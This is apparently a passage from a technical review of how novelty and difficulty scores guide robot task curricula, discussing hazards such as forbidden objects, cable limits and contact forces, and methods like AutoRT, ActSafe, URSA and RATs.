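None of these formulas includes a term for injury or damage. If the drawer in the illustration were full of glasses, or the toolbox could fall on someone's foot, every number in the table would stay the same. A success rate would reflect damage only if the success check counted damage as failure.

A novelty score can even rise when the agent is harmed. When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus from random network distillation during a game of Montezuma's Revenge, many of its peaks came when the player lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The bonus was working as intended, since it is meant to reward rare events like these.

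In their study of prediction error, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal so that death would be "avoided only if it is boring". The agents tended to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. That protection depends on the game restoring everything to a familiar state. A robot that drops a glass leaves broken pieces on the floor, which may be harder to predict than the intact glass.

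Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that more meaningful exploration could be safer in the real world, because aimless movements can cause damage. But their main results cover interactions and task rewards in simulation, and they told GPT-4 to choose the more interesting image, not the safer one. Zhang, Ge and colleagues handle safety separately from the score. After their system has chosen a task for its novelty and difficulty, one of its agents checks the robot code for unsafe patterns before the code runs.

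## How novelty pressure leads physical robots to hazards

Every task is new to a robot at the start of a run, so dangerous and harmless tasks receive similar novelty scores. If the robot then practises the harmless tasks and avoids the dangerous ones, only the harmless tasks become less novel. The scoring then unintentionally favours the tasks the robot has avoided.

### The avoided-task argument

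Suppose a table holds ten harmless objects and a knife that the rules forbid the robot to touch. The robot picks its next object using the count bonus, 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times it has tried that object. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) credits a bonus of this kind to Bellemare and colleagues. After 24 tries, a harmless object has a bonus of 1/√25, or 0.2, while the untouched knife still has a bonus of 1.0.

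In this illustration, the robot chooses at random in proportion to the bonuses:

| Tries of each harmless object | Bonus of each harmless object | Bonus of the knife | Chance of choosing the knife next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 24 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 50% |

If the robot always chose the highest bonus instead, it would choose the knife as soon as it had tried everything else once. The knife's count is zero because of a rule, but a stapler the robot had overlooked would also have a count of zero, and the score doesn't reflect the difference.

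Something outside the score, such as a task filter, then has to stop the robot each time. Every rejection leaves the knife's count at zero, so the proposer keeps submitting tasks that use it. If the filter missed 5% of these tasks and its errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 submissions got through. Real errors are probably not independent, since a filter tends to give the same answer to the same sentence. But a proposer that rewords its tasks gives the filter new chances to make a mistake.

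The pressure fades as the robot handles the knife, which after 24 tries would score 0.2 like everything else. A count bonus therefore pushes a robot to try each hazard a few times rather than seek danger indefinitely. However, even one try with a pan of hot oil may cause unacceptable harm.

The argument applies to scores based on distance from earlier images, which work much like counts. It also applies to scores based on disagreement between models, because models with no data on knives may continue to make different predictions about them. It applies less well to learning progress, because an untried task has no progress to measure and its priority depends on the starting value the designer chose. Most untried tasks are harmless, so much of what a novelty score adds is ordinary variety.

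A count bonus also doesn't reliably lead an agent to gather useful evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that in a toy alarm problem, every policy that maximizes the bonus over a long enough run skips the inspection step.

### Keeping hazards out of the score

A developer can keep novelty scoring from leading a robot to hazards by removing dangerous objects, such as knives, from the list of candidates before scoring. AutoRT's staff took objects that were unsafe for a robot out of the rooms and also told the language model not to use them.

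Excluding dangerous objects protects only against the ones the developer lists. If the developer bans knives but forgets letter openers, a letter opener that the robot has rarely handled will have one of the highest remaining novelty bonuses. Novelty scoring therefore tends to lead the robot to gaps in the list. Banning objects also doesn't stop the robot from doing permitted tasks in dangerous ways.

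Another approach is to subtract expected harm:

score = novelty − λ × expected harm

Here λ sets how much harm counts. The subtracted penalty must exceed 0.8 to rank the knife below a harmless object with a bonus of 0.2, and the required penalty approaches 1 as the harmless objects' bonuses approach zero. A penalty of 1 is always enough for this bonus, which never exceeds 1. Prediction error may have no such ceiling, so a sufficiently surprising result could outweigh a fixed penalty. Harm is also hardest to estimate for a task that the robot has never tried.

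A developer can instead measure novelty only among permitted outcomes. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, did this with URSA, a system in which a four-legged robot teaches itself different ways of moving. URSA keeps a store of 4,096 movement patterns and samples its next target from patterns near those in the store. It adds an entry only if the robot is in a safe state, which in the walking experiments means upright, so a fall can never count as a new skill, however unusual it is. Once the store is full, URSA discards the entry with the closest neighbour each time it adds a new one, which increases the variety of safe movements.

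This removes the incentive to fall, but the robot can still fall while attempting something else, so Grillotti and colleagues also limit the future cost that the system predicts for each skill. When that cost is too high, training prioritizes safety over both earning reward and performing the chosen skill.

Counting rejections as tries would be a simpler change. After 24 rejections, the knife's bonus would also be 0.2, so the proposer would suggest the knife about as often as a cup. The filter would still be necessary, but it would no longer have to block the same forbidden task more and more often.

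### AutoRT's 259-task audit

AutoRT's proposer never received a novelty score, so the argument about avoided tasks does not describe it directly. Its push for variety came from the wording of the teleoperation prompt. The audit of 259 proposals from 64 scenes gives some idea of the cost:

| | Proposed | Rejected by the filter | Accepted by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 228 | 28 | 200 |
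| Unsuitable tasks | 31 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 259 | 45 | 214 |
| Unsuitable share | 12.0% | 37.8% | 6.5% |

The filter roughly halved the share of unsuitable tasks, but it missed 14 of the 31 (45%). This miss rate is uncertain because there were so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 62%.

"Unsuitable" covers both tasks that the robot could not do and tasks that it should not do. Peeling a banana, for example, would count because it takes two arms. Ahn and colleagues do not separate the two kinds, so anywhere from none to all of the 14 tasks could have been dangerous. The human operators refused all 14, so the robots carried out none of them.

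All 14 errors came from proposals for teleoperators. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to forcing the proposals to be highly diverse, which is plausible, since the same filter let through no unsuitable tasks intended for the script or RT-2. But the conditions also differed in other ways. The filter's instructions describe the script as able only to pick up objects and teleoperation simply as asking a human for help, which gives much less basis for rejecting an odd task meant for a person. Ahn and colleagues also don't report how many of the 259 proposals came from each prompt. If most were for teleoperation, most of the errors would probably have occurred there anyway.

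The audit is moderate evidence that a demand for variety produces more tasks someone has to refuse, and weak evidence that it produces more dangerous tasks. Running the teleoperation prompt on the same 64 scenes with and without its request for creative motions would help settle the matter.

### The spoken-score pilot

In a small pilot study, Ahn and colleagues used a novelty score to influence the human supervisor rather than the robot. After each episode, the robot spoke its visual-diversity score aloud, and the supervisor rearranged the scene before the next episode to try to raise the score.

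The resulting scenes had more clutter, tables at odd angles, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs. The supervisors made all these changes; the task proposer had no access to the score. Ahn and colleagues present the result as a benefit because the score gave people immediate feedback on how varied their data was.

This score uses only the first and last images, so turning a table counts as new even if the arm makes the same motion as before. The pilot's new scenes may well have been useful, since real rooms contain crooked tables and things on chairs. But some of these changes could also make an object more likely to fall or a robot more likely to bump into something. Ahn and colleagues report no accidents in the pilot and do not give success rates for the rearranged scenes.

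A robot that could move furniture and was rewarded for the score would have the same incentive as the supervisors, but it might not have their sense of what could tip over. The pilot did not test such a robot, so it provides evidence about the score's incentives but not about how robots respond to them.

### The iCub and its shoulder cables

The clearest hardware example of curiosity leading a robot towards its own limits is the work of Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) with the iCub, a humanoid robot with cable-driven shoulders. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, they warn that a controller that ignores the cables' limits and collisions between body parts "can and will break the iCub's cables".

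They therefore added a protective controller, which calculates virtual forces that push the robot away from collisions and joint limits. The learning agent could request any movement, and the controller would deflect the arm if necessary.

The first experiment covered 81 arm poses with 16 possible moves from each, or 1,296 moves. Frank and colleagues compared a curious agent, which earned a reward for information gain, with one that moved at random and one that always chose the least-tried move from its current pose. The curious agent tried every move in about half the time the least-tried agent needed. Over 4,000 moves, it also spread its attempts more evenly, except that it repeated many times the few moves that ran the arm into its cable limits.

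The reward formula explains the repeats. Frank and colleagues give worked examples of how the reward for a move declines with further tries:

| Further tries | Arm goes where intended | Arm always ends in the same unexpected place | Arm ends somewhere different each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0345 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0283 |

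After three more tries, a move that always ends in the same unexpected place is worth twice as much as a normal one, and an erratic move is worth more than five times as much. The cable limits kept deflecting the arm, so moves that hit them stayed interesting for longer.

This danger arises differently from the one with the knife. The agent had not avoided these moves but returned to them because they went wrong. A robot's movements often go wrong near the limits of its body or when it hits something, so a system could reach danger this way even if it never proposed a forbidden object.

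The repeated attempts also helped the agent learn which arm movements the cables would prevent, which it needed to know to plan its movements. The protective controller let it learn this without breaking the cables. The experiment measures how often the agent chose moves near its limits, not how much damage curiosity causes, because Frank and colleagues ran all three agents with the controller on.

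### Contact forces in a robot hand

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured something closer to damage. They worked with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose tendons wear out, both in simulation and on hardware. They defined impact as the increase in force from one reading to the next:

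impact = max(0, next force − current force)

By this definition, pressing gradually up to 20 newtons is gentle and reaching 20 newtons all at once is not.

In simulation, they first rewarded an agent only for surprise, using the prediction error of a model of the hand and a block. In trials with any contact, the largest impact was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. They then subtracted a penalty that rose steeply with impact. For one finger, an impact of *m* newtons cost

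penalty = *m* × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(2(*m* − 2))))

This comes to about 0.12 for one newton and almost 5 for five newtons. With the penalty, the largest impacts fell to between 0 and 5 newtons.

Subtracting harm from the reward also discouraged contact. The agent with the penalty and a reward for general surprise explored unusual hand positions but touched the block much less. Huang and colleagues also gave agents the task of pressing the block with more than five newtons. Agents with the penalty and no reward for surprise learned to avoid all contact, because they encountered the penalty before they discovered the reward for pressing. A robot that subtracts harm in this way when choosing what to practice could end up with a curriculum of very safe but very trivial tasks.

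The solution was to reward surprise about the penalty itself, mainly where the penalty was small. This gave the agent an incentive to try light contact but not to hit the block hard. It learned to press gently about as quickly as an agent without a penalty learned to press at all.

These results don't show that curiosity makes a robot rougher. The first simulated comparison tested surprise with and without a penalty, but included no agent that moved at random. Agents that trained only on the pressing task also hit the block hard. On the real hand, both a random agent and one using the 2017 curiosity method often exceeded 5 newtons. Rough contact may simply result from an untrained hand exploring.

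### Falls, pitfalls and lost robots

Grillotti and colleagues had a walking robot, a Unitree A1, practise on hardware for five hours. They note that falling can damage the robot. They also had to bring it back by hand whenever it left the practice area, because the system had no mechanism for returning it. They compared their method, URSA, with two other ways of learning to walk, so the results do not show how many more falls the robot would have had without its safety limits.

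URSA uses unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent earns a reward for developing behaviours that differ from one another. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods may teach simulated agents to trip and roll, or to head for pitfalls and other hazardous areas. Rolling on the floor can earn the reward because it differs from walking. The researchers reduced these behaviours by training a network on fewer than eight instruction videos and using it to adjust the reward.

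*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) similarly says that many of these methods produce overly aggressive or unsafe behaviour. Its system learns entirely in simulation, which confines early mistakes to software, and receives an added reward for safe behaviour. The finished skills then run on a real four-legged robot. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), which tests agents in a simulated room with hazards, warns that an unconstrained search for skills can produce unsafe ones. It also found that making one weight in its formula negative could produce skills contrary to human values.

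The simulated evidence is therefore more direct than the hardware evidence. None of the hardware studies here reports an injury, and none compares breakages on the same robot with and without a novelty score. A count of accidents under curiosity would need that comparison because objects can also go missing without a novelty score, as Mirchandani and colleagues' oven mitt did when it fell out of reach.

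### Safe exploration and ActSafe

Researchers on safe exploration try to let a robot seek out the unfamiliar without crossing a fixed limit on harm. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, train a model of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings and estimate how uncertain the model is. During exploration, ActSafe chooses the plan with

the greatest total uncertainty, provided that the worst plausible cost ≤ *d*

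where *d* is the most harm the designer will accept. The worst plausible cost is the highest that any model consistent with the data predicts.

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a push will knock over a glass as 0%, 0%, 10%, 10% and 80%, and the limit is 30%. A planner that uses the average, 20%, would allow the push. ActSafe would forbid it because one estimate is above the limit. The models' disagreement raises the push's novelty score but also leads ActSafe to forbid it. If further data from safer pushes brought all five estimates below 30%, ActSafe could then allow the push.

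As and colleagues first tested this on two simulated control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, running each method for ten episodes. ActSafe stayed within the safety limits throughout learning. A version that planned with the average model broke them, as did OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without safety limits. Plots for the pendulum show that ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of possible states well. ActSafe did somewhat worse on the final task, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

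This is good evidence that limits matter when an agent seeks uncertainty, but it does not isolate the effect of seeking uncertainty, because all three methods did that. A comparison by As and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect. In three simulated navigation tasks with rare rewards, they compared ActSafe with a greedy version that pursued only the task reward. ActSafe learned much more and exceeded the safety limit in only one task. They do not state how often the greedy version exceeded the limit, so the comparison shows that the bonus helps learning but not how it affects safety.

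The bonus may even help with safety over time. ActSafe starts with plans that the designer already knows to be safe and allows others only as its uncertainty shrinks. An agent that repeated familiar plans would never find out which others were safe. This is almost the reverse of the knife example, because ActSafe sets the safety limit first and counts novelty only within it.

ActSafe's guarantee requires a safe starting set and a known cost function, which would be hard to provide for a robot in a kitchen. For the navigation tasks, which used camera images, As and colleagues did not penalise unsafe behaviour during the first 200,000 steps of practice. That was less than 5% of the total data, but on a real robot it is when the model has the least training data. After this period, ActSafe exceeded the safety limits much less than the methods they compared it with.

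A later method from the same group no longer needs a separate novelty bonus. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require each plan to stay within the limits under every model in a sampled set, and they guide exploration by constraining uncertainty. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that a robot can explore effectively without a separate novelty bonus.

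Related methods now cover VLAs, the kind of executor that PlayWorld uses. According to the survey *Physical AI*, SafeVLA adds safety costs to VLA training and lowers the total cost without reducing task success on its benchmark. It has also had some real-world tests of picking up objects. But a limit on expected cost only constrains the average, so a robot allowed one broken glass per hundred attempts can break a glass and still be within its limit. The survey also describes methods that block unsafe actions directly, during learning and afterwards. Their guarantees depend on how well a simplified model matches the real situation, which is hard to ensure when a task involves a lot of contact.

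## Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty

A robot that avoids hazards can still spend all its practice on tasks it has mastered or will never manage. One remedy is to choose tasks of intermediate difficulty, which the robot sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Pappalardo and colleagues call this a widely used principle in automatic curricula. Applying it requires little more than a record of successes and failures. The usual formula comes from the variance of a single attempt's outcome.

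### The variance of a pass-or-fail attempt

Record a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance of success. The average result is then *p*. A success is 1 − *p* above the average and a failure is *p* below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the variance peaks at 0.25. The variance falls to zero for a task the robot has mastered (*p* = 1) and for one it can't do at all (*p* = 0), because every attempt then has the same result. Multiplying by four gives a score between 0 and 1:

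| Success rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4*p*(1 − *p*) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat in the middle, so a rough estimate of the success rate is often good enough. It is also symmetric, so a task the robot fails nine times in ten gets the same score as one it completes nine times in ten.

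Variance matters because many learning methods compare attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, is a clear example. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt receives a weight. According to the formula in the survey by Yang and colleagues,

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts, this happens about 66% of the time at a success rate of 95%, but less than 1% of the time at 50%.

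If a share *p* of the group succeeds, the average size of the weights is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which also peaks at *p* = 0.5. *Learning on the Job* (2025), a study of language models that train on problems selected for a target task, gives this as a reason to aim for a 50% success rate. In that study, balancing relevance with difficulty helped when the model was initially much too weak for most of the target problems.

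The argument is weaker for a robot that only imitates its own successes, as SOAR's comparison policy did. It learns nothing from comparing successes with failures, so there is no particular reason to aim for a 50% success rate. Mastered tasks still teach it little, and impossible tasks give it no successes to imitate.

### Goal generators, self-play and learnability

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) described an early system that chose goals using a range of success rates instead of a formula. They trained one neural network to propose places for a simulated robot to reach and another to judge whether those goals were at the right level of difficulty. A goal qualified if the robot had reached it in 10 to 90% of recent attempts. The lower limit excluded goals that gave the robot no reward to learn from, and the upper limit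 reduced the risk that training would keep returning to a few mastered goals.

In a maze with several paths, the average success rate over all reachable places rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. The exact limits of the target difficulty range hardly mattered, which fits the flat shape of the variance curve. A version that learned from every attempted goal, whatever its difficulty, performed worse for a simulated four-legged robot. Even with the full system, only about 20% of the goals generated for that robot in a U-shaped maze fell within the target range.

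The untrained robot failed at almost every random goal, so Florensa and colleagues let it move around and used the places it happened to reach as its first goals.

Asymmetric self-play chooses tasks through a contest between two policies instead of a measured range. Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, scaled it up at OpenAI using a simulated arm. One policy, Alice, moves objects on a table. The other, Bob, starts from the same layout and tries to reproduce her final arrangement. Alice earns one point for setting a valid goal and five more if Bob fails. She loses three points if the goal leaves an object outside a permitted area.

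Alice is rewarded when Bob fails, but she can't set impossible tasks because she can only choose goals that she has just reached herself. When Bob fails, her movements serve as a demonstration for him. Without these demonstrations, he failed every type of test task. With the demonstrations, he learned to push, flip, pick up and stack blocks, while a policy trained on the most complete hand-designed curriculum never learned to pick up or stack them.

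The contest also led to some strange goals, such as building a tower and keeping it balanced with a joint of the arm, which Alice learned to do. Plappert and colleagues present this as a sign of variety, but on a real table the blocks might fall to the floor. They ran the method only in simulation because Bob must start from exactly the same layout as Alice, and a physical robot would have to restore that layout before each of his turns.

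*No Regrets* (2024) compared ways of selecting training levels in simulated navigation. A score of 1 − *p*, which favours levels the agent fails, worked very well when every level had a solution but poorly otherwise, because it gave priority to unsolvable levels. The score *p*(1 − *p*), often known as learnability, does not require every level to be solvable, since a level the agent never solves scores zero. Selecting by learnability left average success about the same as with other methods but made the agent more reliable on the levels it found hardest.

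Tether and FIND choose tasks by criteria closer to 1 − *p* and rely on demonstrations or a feasibility check to exclude impossible tasks. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) still uses learnability, with *p* calculated as the number of successes divided by the number of episodes.

### RATs: novelty multiplied by difficulty

Robotics Agent Teams (RATs), the system that Zhang, Ge and colleagues built at Berkeley, applies the same formula to tasks that a language model writes in words. In each round of play, the proposer receives a description of the scene, a summary of the robot's skills and their success rates, and a short history of recent attempts. It suggests several tasks, and software ranks them by

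score = novelty × 4*r*(1 − *r*)

Novelty is the average count bonus over the task's pairings of objects and skills, and *r* is the estimated reliability of the required skills. The score is the product of the two, so a task needs both novelty and reliable skills to score well, and an unfamiliar task that is almost certainly impossible ranks low. The ranking can also include a bonus for retrying a promising failure and a penalty for closely resembling a recent task.

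A skill that has worked once in one attempt has a raw success rate of 100%, which is poor evidence of reliability. RATs therefore uses the Wilson lower bound, the bottom of a confidence interval for the true rate. If a skill has a raw success rate *f* over *n* uses, the bound is

*r* = [*f* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The bound is well below the raw rate when there are few attempts and approaches it as more accumulate. If a task needs several skills, RATs averages their bounds.

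This caution changes which tasks rank highest. The table applies the formula to skills that the robot has used 12 times:

| Successes in 12 uses | Raw rate | Wilson bound | Score from raw rate | Score from bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.73 |

With so few attempts, the rule favours skills that work about three-quarters of the time rather than half. A skill that has never failed also outranks one that has succeeded five times in 12, until it reaches 17 straight successes. The bound keeps the robot from overrating a lucky success, but it also means the rule takes longer to stop choosing tasks the robot has mastered.

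Averaging causes a different error. Suppose a task needs one skill with a bound of 0.9 and another with a bound of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the task gets the maximum difficulty score. But if both steps must succeed and are independent, the chance of completing the task is only 9%, which would give a score of 0.33.

### The tissue-box lift

Zhang and colleagues published a full record of how one task was chosen in the 15th round of play in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated indoor scenes. The robot could see a spray bottle, a cloth, a tissue box, a toilet and a cabinet. Software removed the toilet because it was out of reach, and the proposer suggested five tasks with the remaining objects.

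| Proposed task | Novelty | *r* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the cabinet's top drawer closed | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | Not chosen |
| Pull the partly open drawer further out | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | Not chosen |
| Lift the tissue box | 1.0 | 0.1933 | 0.6236 | Chosen |
| Put the cloth in the open drawer | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Not chosen |
| Pick up the cloth | None | None | 0 | Rejected as unsupported in this setup |

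The lifting skill had succeeded in 5 of 12 uses, a raw rate of 0.417. The Wilson lower bound on that rate was 0.1933, and 4 × 0.1933 × 0.8067 gives 0.6236. The robot had no skill for putting things inside a drawer, so RATs used a default of 0.05 for that task.

The drawer tasks scored 0.36 because RATs gave them an *r* of 0.9. This figure took into account baseline rates for opening and closing the gripper, as well as a learned skill for pushing drawers closed. The robot had used that skill only once, and it succeeded. On that record alone, the skill's Wilson bound would have been 0.21 and the drawer tasks would have scored about 0.66, slightly higher than the lift. The lift's clear win therefore depended on both the robot's record on similar tasks and how RATs matched the tasks to existing skills.

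All four attempts to lift the tissue box then failed. This is not very surprising. If the attempts were independent, the chance of four failures in a row would be 42% at a success rate of 0.1933 and 12% at the raw rate. They were not fully independent, because the system revised its code after each one. RATs traced the failures to poor centring of the grasp and drafted a new function to correct it.

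### Success rates after play

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned skills on 60 new tasks in LIBERO-PRO. A baseline agent, which writes robot code using only basic commands, attempted each task ten times. They then gave this agent skills learned in 50 rounds of play, where the tasks were either random or chosen by RATs. They also tested the skills in the full RATs system, which checks each step and diagnoses failures, with five attempts per task.

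| Agent at test time | No play | Random play | Selected play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full RATs system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Selected play clearly beat random play on average. Skills from random play helped so little that the gain could be due to chance. More computation at test time was not a good substitute for play either. The baseline agent reached only 26.0% when it had 15 turns per task instead of ten, which roughly matched the computation spent on play.

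The gain was uneven, however. The test tasks fell into three groups, concerning objects, goals and spatial arrangements. With the baseline agent, success on the object group averaged 24% after random play and 49% after selected play. The other two groups together averaged 25% after random play and 24% after selected play. With the full system, success was higher after selected play in all three groups.

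The experiment also compares the full RATs proposer with random tasks. It includes no version that keeps the language model and the novelty term but drops 4*r*(1 − *r*), so the contribution of difficulty targeting is unknown. The language model's choice of sensible tasks may account for much of the gain.

In MolmoSpaces, the skills helped the baseline agent with some tasks and not others:

| Type of task | No play | Selected play |
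|---|---|---|
| Opening | 14% | 17% |
| Closing | 36% | 62% |
| Picking | 23% | 14% |
| Pick-and-place | 11% | 10% |
| Average | 21.0% | 25.8% |

Closing tasks accounted for almost all of the improvement, while picking became less reliable. Picking success fell from 23% to 14%, which chance could explain with 100 trials in each condition, but it also fell in the full system, from 45% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can do harm when the agent uses it on an unsuitable task.

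The evidence from real hardware is modest but consistent with the averages. Skills learned in LIBERO-PRO raised success at picking up a cube and placing it in a bowl from 30.0% to 38.8% over 80 trials. All the play was in simulation, so these trials test whether the skills transfer, but not whether a physical robot could safely practise at this level of difficulty.

### Six lifts in ten tasks

Novelty did not affect the choice of the tissue box, because every valid task had the maximum novelty score of 1.0. Each task paired an action with a target for the first time, so it counted as new even if the action was familiar.

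Six of the previous ten tasks had been to lift something: a lever, a sandal, a button, a toothpaste tube, an iron and a videocassette. The proposer changed the target each time to comply with its instructions, which were to vary its tasks and not to repeat the same verb with the same target.

If RATs had instead applied its count bonus to the type of action over those ten tasks, lifting would have had a novelty of 1/√7, or 0.38, and a total score of 0.24. Opening, which was untried, would have kept its novelty of 1.0 and been chosen with a score of 0.36. The difficulty term would have been the same, so in this case the definition of novelty determined whether the robot did another lift.

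Zhang and colleagues recovered 49 of the run's 50 proposals, which cover more than 30 categories of object but only seven types of action, mostly pulling and lifting. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty did not prevent this repetition, because a robot that is moderately good at lifting can find moderately difficult lifts in almost any room.

Some of this repetition was useful. Pulling a drawer handle, dragging a flat tag and sliding a shoe all involve horizontal motion but need different grasps. After learning to slide a shoe, the robot reused part of the code to slide a speaker. Repeated lifts might similarly have taught it to handle objects of different shapes, but the picking results show little evidence of that.

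A difficulty score also doesn't measure whether a task is relevant to the robot's eventual job. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *GACL* that open-ended robot curricula often drift toward irrelevant tasks. Their system trains simulated robots on generated tasks but regularly mixes in examples from the intended setting. Its success rates exceeded those of the best earlier methods by 6.8% in wheeled navigation and 6.1% in four-legged walking. Other parts of the system also differed, so the mixing may not explain the whole gain.

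A strict difficulty rule stops scheduling mastered tasks. The robot may then get worse at them, and without new attempts the decline would go unnoticed. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends continuing to cover earlier cases for this reason. Florensa and colleagues drew a third of their practice goals from an archive of old ones, and Plappert and colleagues ran a fifth of their games against earlier versions of Alice or Bob.

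### OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and MAGELLAN

According to Pappalardo and colleagues, OMNI (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2024) combines a curriculum based on learning progress with a foundation model used to assess which tasks are interesting. This is meant to exclude trivial variations, since an agent can make measurable progress at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, without learning anything very different.

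OMNI's experiments included Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with many such variations in the task list. Agents learned more with OMNI than with randomly chosen tasks or with learning progress alone. The comparison with learning progress is relevant to RATs because it suggests that assessing variety can improve on a signal based only on performance. A model might label a seventh lift uninteresting when given a list of the previous six, although nobody has tested this in RATs.

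OMNI chooses tasks from a list that people prepared, while OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to write the code for each new simulated environment and its reward. The model receives examples of earlier tasks, including ones the agent failed, and tries to write a new one that the agent could learn. Another check compares the new task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. In the experiments, simulated robots faced a growing collection of obstacle courses and other challenges. The approach requires simulation because code can't create a new physical room for a robot.

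MAGELLAN, by Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), addresses the shortage of data on each task. It trains a language-model agent to predict its success rates, and therefore its learning progress, from the wording of its goals. Practice on one goal can then change the predictions for similar goals that the agent has not attempted. In a text-based environment with a large set of goals, many of them impossible, agents using MAGELLAN mastered the feasible goals, while those using other ways of estimating progress did not.

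None of these three studies used a physical robot. Their extra signals can also be wrong, for example when tasks with similar wording, such as "lift the mug" and "lift the full mug", are physically very different. Pappalardo and colleagues add that approaches like OMNI's assess tasks individually and do not account for how practising one task affects the learning of others.

In Jiang and colleagues' system for writing optimisation problems, problems of medium difficulty only help set a target for the structure of new ones, such as how many constraints they have and how these interact. The proposer's reward depends on that structure, and this worked better than basing it on how often the solver succeeded. A comparable reward for robots would need a measure of physical structure, such as the number and order of contacts, which is much harder to extract from a sentence.

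### Coin flips, small samples and faulty checks

A task with a random result can keep the highest possible difficulty score forever. The success rate for the two-coloured token in the earlier illustration stays at 50% however much the robot practises. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to such randomness. Florensa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot can learn to reliably reach every reachable goal, which is untrue of a coin toss. In RATs, the novelty term would gradually reduce the token's score, but a differently coloured token would start at the full score.

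Less obvious cases are probably more common. If a worn gripper limits a robot to 85% success at a task, its difficulty score stays at 0.51 however long the robot practises, and the rule keeps treating the task as if the robot had much left to learn.

The success rate is also hard to estimate. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of producing no successes in ten attempts, which would make it look impossible. After a single attempt, the measured rate is either 0 or 1, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for every task. More attempts help only if the robot's ability stays about the same while it makes them. *Learning on the Job* deals with this by starting with a guess for each problem and updating it during training. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) measures success only over the last episodes of each trial run, after the agent has had time to adapt, but it bases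 each estimate on only one run.

RATs reduces the need for data by pooling attempts that use the same skill. Pooling has its own cost, which *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses for language models. If μ is the average success rate in a group of tasks and τ² is the variance of the success rates within it, the average learnability is

μ(1 − μ) − τ²

Suppose a robot succeeds at lifting boxes 95% of the time and flat objects 5% of the time, and it attempts each equally often. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests the maximum learnability of 0.25. But τ², the variance in success rates across the tasks, is 0.2025, so the true average learnability is only 0.0475. The average is low because every task is either easy or nearly impossible.

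The lifts before the tissue box may reflect a similar problem. The robot succeeded with the lever, sandal, button and iron but failed with the toothpaste tube and videocassette. In one failed attempt the fingers closed above the thin tube, and in another the grasp point was below the surface of the table. *Goldilocks RL* addresses the mixing problem by training its selector to predict how much the results of repeated attempts vary, instead of the average success rate. This works for a language model that can easily attempt each question several times, but a robot would have to make those attempts physically.

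Errors in the success check can be worse still, because they can make an impossible task look ideal. Suppose a check recognises every real success but also passes a third of failures, roughly as SOAR's did. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = *p* + (1 − *p*)/3

| True success rate | Measured rate | Correct score | Score from measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0 | 0.89 |
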